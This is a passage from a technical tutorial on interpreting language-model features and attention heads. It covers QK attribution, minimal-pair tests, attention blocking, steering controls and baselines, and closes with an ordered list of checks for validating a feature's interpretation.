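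A head can also read one kind of token if it is present and another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. We can't see this by looking at one pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the attributions for the competing positions, but someone has to inspect them by hand.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found that some tokens weaken features in GPT-2 Small by drawing attention away from other tokens. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to an earlier "://". If the word "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. The feature therefore partly encodes the absence of "twitter", which a labeller is unlikely to notice in the texts that activate it.

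In another test, adding more copies of distracting words to the beginning of texts made the features weaker. In natural text, 5% to 25% of examples with the right pair of tokens also contained a distractor.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, build the competition into the score by subtracting the average score of the other positions:

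relative score of k = S(q, k) − average of S(q, k′) over all other positions k′

Terms that are equal everywhere now disappear. If a position gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative score is positive.

### Reading a head without a dictionary

Franco and colleagues split the relative score without using dictionary features. A singular value decomposition rewrites the head's matrix as

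W_QK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction on the query side, each v is one on the key side, and σ is the strength of the link between them. The u's are mutually orthogonal, and so are the v's. In a toy model trained with known features, the directions lined up with the features that determined the head's attention.

Real models don't come with a list of true features to compare against, so the researchers instead tested the prediction that, if the directions match features, a few of them should account for most of a relative score. The task was to complete sentences like "Bob gave a drink to" with the right name. In Pythia-160M, one to four pairs of directions were typically enough for the heads they examined, and the number was mostly small in GPT-2 as well. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the directions.

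The count may make the scores look simpler than they are. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative score, so one large positive term can be enough even if many others cancel out. The method needs no training, but someone has to interpret its unlabeled directions.

If we already suspect what a head is looking at, we can search for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, take pairs of query and key vectors that match in one respect, such as category, and pairs that don't. They compute

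ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

where q and k are the head's query and key vectors. The main directions of ΔC show where the head encodes that respect. This is a relative of the averaged directions, applied to pairs of vectors.

One experiment gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct texts that put nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question about which box held one of them. Some attention heads found the box by the object's place in the order, using two or three dimensions, and by the object's identity, using nine or ten. Exchanging both kinds of information between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while exchanging only one kind moved less. Part of the attention score remained unexplained, and the method can only find kinds of match that researchers think to test.

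### Position and shared work

The formula for QK attribution assumes that a score depends only on the contents of the two vectors. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions (rotary positional encoding). The score then becomes

S(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K x_k

where τ is the distance between the two positions and R_τ is the rotation. We can still expand it into pairs of features, but the same pair may raise the score at a short distance and lower it at a long one. In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues left open how the model would choose the most recent of several names with titles.

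Several heads can also share one job. When Kamath and colleagues changed the keys of some heads in that case, later heads compensated by reading "Sally". When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* how such sharing can be built into the weights. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple parts that can each span all the heads in a layer. Removing a single part on the query side sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Studying the heads one at a time would have made this one behavior look like several.

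Another query-side part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active on most of them, but it usually affects the model's output only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because only those words activate the key-side parts it matches. The match isn't very precise, so a verb late in a text can also attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

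## Tests that change the text or the activations

A trace or a QK attribution explains a feature in one particular text. To check the explanation, we can change the text or the activations and see whether the feature changes as expected. Most published tests of this kind use linear probes, averaged directions or just the model's answers, and only a few use dictionary features.

### Changing one fact at a time

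The cheapest test is a minimal pair, two texts that differ in a single respect. Take "Everyone lined up to be measured. Alice is tall. Bob is tall." and suppose that a "tall" feature is active at the period after Bob's sentence. The feature could describe Bob, Alice or the passage, or it could predict the next words. Each possibility implies a different pattern:

| Change | About Bob | About Alice | About the passage | About the next words |
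|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is calm | Stays | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Bob is calm | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Bob's sentence comes before Alice's | Stays | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| The model expects different words next | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes |

Swapping the sentences keeps all the words but puts Bob's sentence first. Nothing about Alice then comes before Bob's period, so a feature about her can't be active there. An echo feature for the previous character should instead be active in Alice's sentence, where it describes Bob.

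Changing the words that actually follow Bob's period has no effect on the vector there, because attention doesn't reach later tokens. If the activation does change, there is a mistake in the setup. The test has to change the model's prediction of the next word instead, for example through an instruction before the text. The likely next word at Bob's period is "tall" after the instruction "When the list ends, repeat the last trait", but not after "When the list ends, write today's date".

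Changing a trait can also change the model's next-token probabilities, so it helps to compare them. A feature that disappears when either trait changes may represent that Alice and Bob are alike. Dictionaries set weak features to zero, so a feature can also disappear when its underlying direction weakens only slightly. Comparing average feature strengths over many names and traits is safer than relying on one pair.

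Even a few short prompts can be informative. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares a feature's activations across a few sentences on the same subject. One feature is active at "is" in both "The person who established a company is", just before "its founder", and "The founder of Oracle is". The study classes it as a feature for saying "founder", a label that fits the first sentence better than the second.

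In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used minimal pairs to test linear probes on 16 open models. Each text listed eight nouns, each with an action word as its "task", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. They changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer matched the new noun's task in 11% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and beat chance (12.5%) in 15 of the 16 models. A probe that had detected only which tasks were in the list, or which came last, would have scored at chance.

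### A direction that may follow the next speaker

Minimal pairs can also separate a particular individual from a role in the conversation. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) first tried dictionary features labelled "pain and suffering", but these often responded to something else. They then computed an averaged direction for pain in 25 open models and measured it just before the model's reply in 420 short conversations. The measurements averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean when the user mistreated the model and 0.60 below it when the user described their own suffering.

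This fits a direction for harm to the model itself, but it also fits a direction for harm to whoever speaks next. The researchers changed the conversations in several ways:

- The user aimed the same insults at themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The average for these conversations fell from +0.58 to +0.12, so the insulting words alone don't explain the activation.
- The two speakers swapped roles, and the researchers measured the direction before the user's reply. The average for mistreatment was +0.46, almost the same as before.
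- The model took on one of nine identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot. The average for mistreatment was between +0.57 and +0.60 for all of them.
- The conversation became a passage in a book that the user was writing. The raw difference between mistreatment and the other speaker's suffering shrank to 22% of its size, although the book setting also cut the general spread of the measurements by almost half.

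The direction thus seems to follow the position of the next speaker more than the model's identity, much like the "present speaker" emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tagliabue and colleagues consider the question open, because a one-line introduction may not be enough to make a model take on a new identity.

### Blocking attention

If a feature at Bob's period gets its content from Alice's sentence, it should weaken when Bob's tokens can't attend to that sentence. To block a path, we set the attention weight A(p,q) from the reading position p to the source position q to zero. The timing affects the head's other weights. Suppose a head's weights are 0.6 for "tall", 0.3 for "Alice" and 0.1 for "is". Setting the weight for "tall" to zero after the model has computed the weights leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.1. Blocking "tall" in the scores, before the softmax, raises them to 0.75 and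 0.25, so the head also copies more from the other tokens, which could have its own effect.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, used the later kind of blocking to test whether the words around a name store information about it. They put 100 famous names into five short texts, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", and asked the open model Qwen3-8B for the name. They counted an answer as exact if the name appeared in its first 12 tokens.

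In one experiment, the final position could attend to every word except the name. The other words could still attend to the name, so their activations might have stored it. Almost all answers were wrong names or not names at all, so the model could not recover the name from the surrounding words.

Those words still mattered. When the researchers instead blocked information about the name from reaching those words, but let it reach the final position directly, the model often had trouble copying the name. Almost half the time it gave another form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five texts, many answers were wrong. One text listed "apple", "mouse", "Nobel" and "flute", and the model gave "Mouse" as the person's name.

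In those two texts, the final position attended much less to the name than before. Restoring the earlier level of attention corrected almost all the wrong answers. The surrounding words seem to have helped the model find the name without holding a usable copy of it.

In one exception, the model gave the right name noticeably more often when the text described Einstein as "a physicist", even though the final position couldn't read the name. Most answers were still wrong. False descriptions didn't help, and "a human" helped very little. He and colleagues conclude that a description can store the name if it is true and closely associated with the person.

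Guessing could explain these results. "A physicist" makes "Einstein" a good guess, while "an athlete" or "a human" doesn't. The names are so famous that the model could often guess correctly, although the researchers argue that descriptions like "a physicist" don't identify anyone. Running the same text with a placeholder instead of the name would show how often guessing works.

The experiments also can't rule out that the surrounding words contain information the final position doesn't use, as Bob's tokens did in Bogdan and Lindsey's study. Blocking the path and measuring the feature itself, instead of the model's answer, would test a dictionary feature more directly.

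### Steering at one entity and asking about another

Steering tests whether a direction matters for a particular question, so the choice of question is important. Suppose we add a "tall" direction at Bob's tokens:

- If it represents an attribute of Bob, the model should become more likely to say that Bob is tall.
- If it represents the previous character, Bogdan and Lindsey's results suggest that direct questions about height will change little, while questions that compare neighbors may change. Steering with such directions also had no effect when they asked the model to recite the whole list.
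- If it is an output feature, the model should tend to write "tall" whatever the question.

Steering at Alice's tokens is harder to interpret because Bob's tokens attend to them, which spreads the change. In one condition of their conflict experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey let the model process the later characters before changing the keys and values at Alice's tokens. The edit could then affect the answer directly from Alice's tokens, but not through Bob's.

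Replacing activations can also transfer more than intended. Suppose we want Bob's token "cool" to carry the information that Alice is uncool, so we replace its vector with the one from a text where Alice is uncool. The copied vector may also encode that the two traits conflict. If the model then outputs that they conflict, we can't tell whether it computed this from Alice's trait or used the copied result. Bogdan and Lindsey used steering in that experiment to avoid this problem.

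A strong steering effect is also weak evidence that a direction describes the text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) built directions from different positions and applied them in the same way to three chat models. The most effective directions came from positions where the model was about to produce the target behavior. Whether the behavior already appeared in the source text did not explain the differences in effectiveness. A direction that steers well may therefore mostly represent upcoming words.

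### Trigger words and word embeddings

A feature can appear to represent a complex property when it responds only to a few words that often accompany that property. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on actual dictionary features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They looked for features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

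They then inserted the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text, usually three words or a short phrase. They measured the effect as

d = (mean activation with the words − mean activation without them) / standard deviation

Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features had a d of at least 0.2, which the researchers count as at least a weak response to the words alone. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% met a stricter threshold of 0.8. Crediting each feature with its strongest response across several ways of inserting the words raises these shares.

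A language model searched for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote ordinary text that activated each feature and reworded reasoning text so that the feature stayed almost inactive. None of the features passed, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". The test is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, so many useful feature labels would probably fail it too.

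Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty favors such cues. Suppose the penalty removes everything below 0.2. A cue word like "wait" has its own direction with strength 0.5, while the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with strength 0.1 each. Together those 100 directions form a vector twice as long as the cue's, but the dictionary keeps only the cue.

For our "tall" feature, we could use the word in texts where nobody is tall, in phrases such as "a tall order" or "tall tales". If the feature is just as active there, it responds to the word and doesn't represent anyone's height.

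A useful baseline for probes and averaged directions is to repeat the analysis on static word vectors, as *World Properties without World Models* did for emotions, places, dates and pain. The table gives the share of variance explained for places and dates. For pain, it gives the probability that a sentence about pain scores higher than one without it, so chance is 0.5.

| Property | Static word vectors | Language models |
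|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | 0.50–0.59 | 0.87 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Year of a person's death | 0.42–0.57 | 0.78 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Pain in a sentence | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 (25 models) |

The language models do better, but word associations alone provide much of what the probes find. A probe result is therefore more convincing if static vectors can't reproduce it. Tagliabue and colleagues computed their pain direction from four sets of static vectors, and it separated painful from painless sentences fairly well. But the difference between mistreatment of the model and the user's suffering ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, compared with +1.03 in the language models.

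Minimal pairs that only rearrange words pass this check automatically, because both texts have the same average word vector. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a different control for probes by shuffling the training labels. If the probe still does well on new texts, its accuracy doesn't depend on a real link between activations and labels.

### Cases where the model answers wrongly

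When a model answers correctly, a probe that detects its upcoming answer gives the same output as one that detects the facts in the text. They differ when the model makes a mistake. If the text says that Bob is tall but the model is about to answer "calm", a feature for the fact should still indicate "tall", while a feature for the upcoming answer should indicate "calm".

On questions that the models got wrong, the probes of Ravulapalli and colleagues still found the right task 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. Averages for individual models ranged from 8% to 65%, so for some models the probe picked up information beyond the answer the model was about to give. The comparison covered 14 models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and excluded two others that made too few mistakes for a reliable estimate.

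A probe could still be reading the model's second-ranked prediction. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model's score for 0 is always 0. Its score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0, and −1 when the right answer is 1. The model therefore always answers 0, even though its scores are enough to work out the right answer. A probe that is right when the model is wrong might be using the same information that the scores contain.

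They checked this on 193 wrong answers from a fully trained model, Pythia-1.4B. A decoder that read the model's final vector was right 14.0% of the time, and one that read the scores was right 18.1% of the time, a difference within chance. Picking one of the six tasks in the text at random would have been right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder worked well enough for a useful comparison. For a single feature, it is easier to look at the scores directly. If "tall" scores just below "calm", an active "tall" feature may still be a prediction.

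### Directions for entities that aren't in the text

Adding a direction for Alice may change the model's answer because of how much it changes the activations, rather than because it represents Alice. The usual control is to add a random direction of the same length. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight models from the wrong answer toward the answer the probe had found. This corrected 10% to 67% of mistakes, depending on the model, while random directions corrected 2% to 18%.

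A direction for someone who isn't in the text, such as Carol, is a stricter control because it was made the same way as the direction for Alice. If both have the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on the direction being Alice's. Few studies include this control. Dawlah and colleagues included it in their role-steering experiment and found that the direction for an absent noun worked about as well as the direction for a noun in the sentence.

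We can also test whether a direction depends on particular names. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) computes averaged directions for questions about the first and the second entity in a text, then swaps one for the other, which should make the model give the other entity's attribute. The paper computes the directions from half of the entities and tests them on the other half, so success can't depend on the names used to compute them.

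### How a test can mislead

An edit can have little or no effect because the model holds the same information in two places. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes a task in which a question named one item of a pair from a text and the model had to find the other. Blocking the final position from reading the token after the named item reduced accuracy by only one percentage point, but blocking it from reading the name as well reduced accuracy to 6%. The paper concludes that the model had copied some of the information forward. Blocking only the later token could have wrongly suggested that it held nothing relevant.

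An edit may also be in the wrong place. When Ravulapalli and colleagues steered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B toward the known correct answer as a control, they fixed only 18% of its mistakes, though the same control fixed up to 100% in other models. For DeepSeek-Coder, a weak result from steering toward the probe's answer is therefore little evidence about whether the probe was right.

Removing a direction has little chance of changing a behavior that a model rarely shows. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain direction from 25 models, 24 responded to hostile messages much as before, but these models rarely expressed distress in the first place. Adding the direction did produce expressions of distress.

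Edits can also produce effects that never occur in the unedited model. Very strong steering may damage unrelated information, so it helps to check the opposite direction and to stay within a feature's natural range, as Che and Li did. It also helps to count new mistakes, because steering with the probe's answer left only 64% to 97% of previously correct answers intact.

A steered model's report may be based on text it has already written. If it has just written that it is in pain, it can report pain by reading that sentence. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared reports from steered models with a control that kept the text but not the injected state. In 90 comparisons for the pain and sadness directions, the models never named pain significantly more often with the injected state than with the text alone.

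### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, since they can rule out an interpretation before anyone edits activations. For a "tall" feature at Bob's period, the order could be:

1. Look at the model's next-token probabilities and at the words the feature promotes. If "tall" is likely to come next, we can say that the feature may be a prediction. If it isn't, a longer-range plan is still possible.
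2. Run minimal pairs with several names and traits, and insert trigger words into unrelated text. If only changes to Alice's trait matter, we can say that the feature depends on Alice's trait in texts of this kind.
3. For a probe or an averaged direction, repeat the analysis with static word vectors and shuffled labels. If both do clearly worse, we can say that the result reflects more than vocabulary or the way the probe was trained.
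4. Collect cases in which the model answers wrongly. If the feature still matches the text, we can say that it doesn't just follow the model's chosen answer. To rule out a runner-up, we also have to check the scores.
5. Block attention from Bob's tokens to Alice's, including any tokens in between that could pass the information on. If the feature disappears, we can say that its activation depends on information from Alice's tokens.
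6. Steer or remove the feature at natural strengths, with random and absent-entity directions as controls, and ask about Alice, about Bob and about the two together. If only some answers change, we can say that the model uses the feature for those questions.

If blocking or steering a feature has no effect, we can say only that this edit didn't matter. To conclude that the model doesn't use the feature, we would also need a control edit at the same place that does have an effect, and tests that block the likely alternative routes at the same time.
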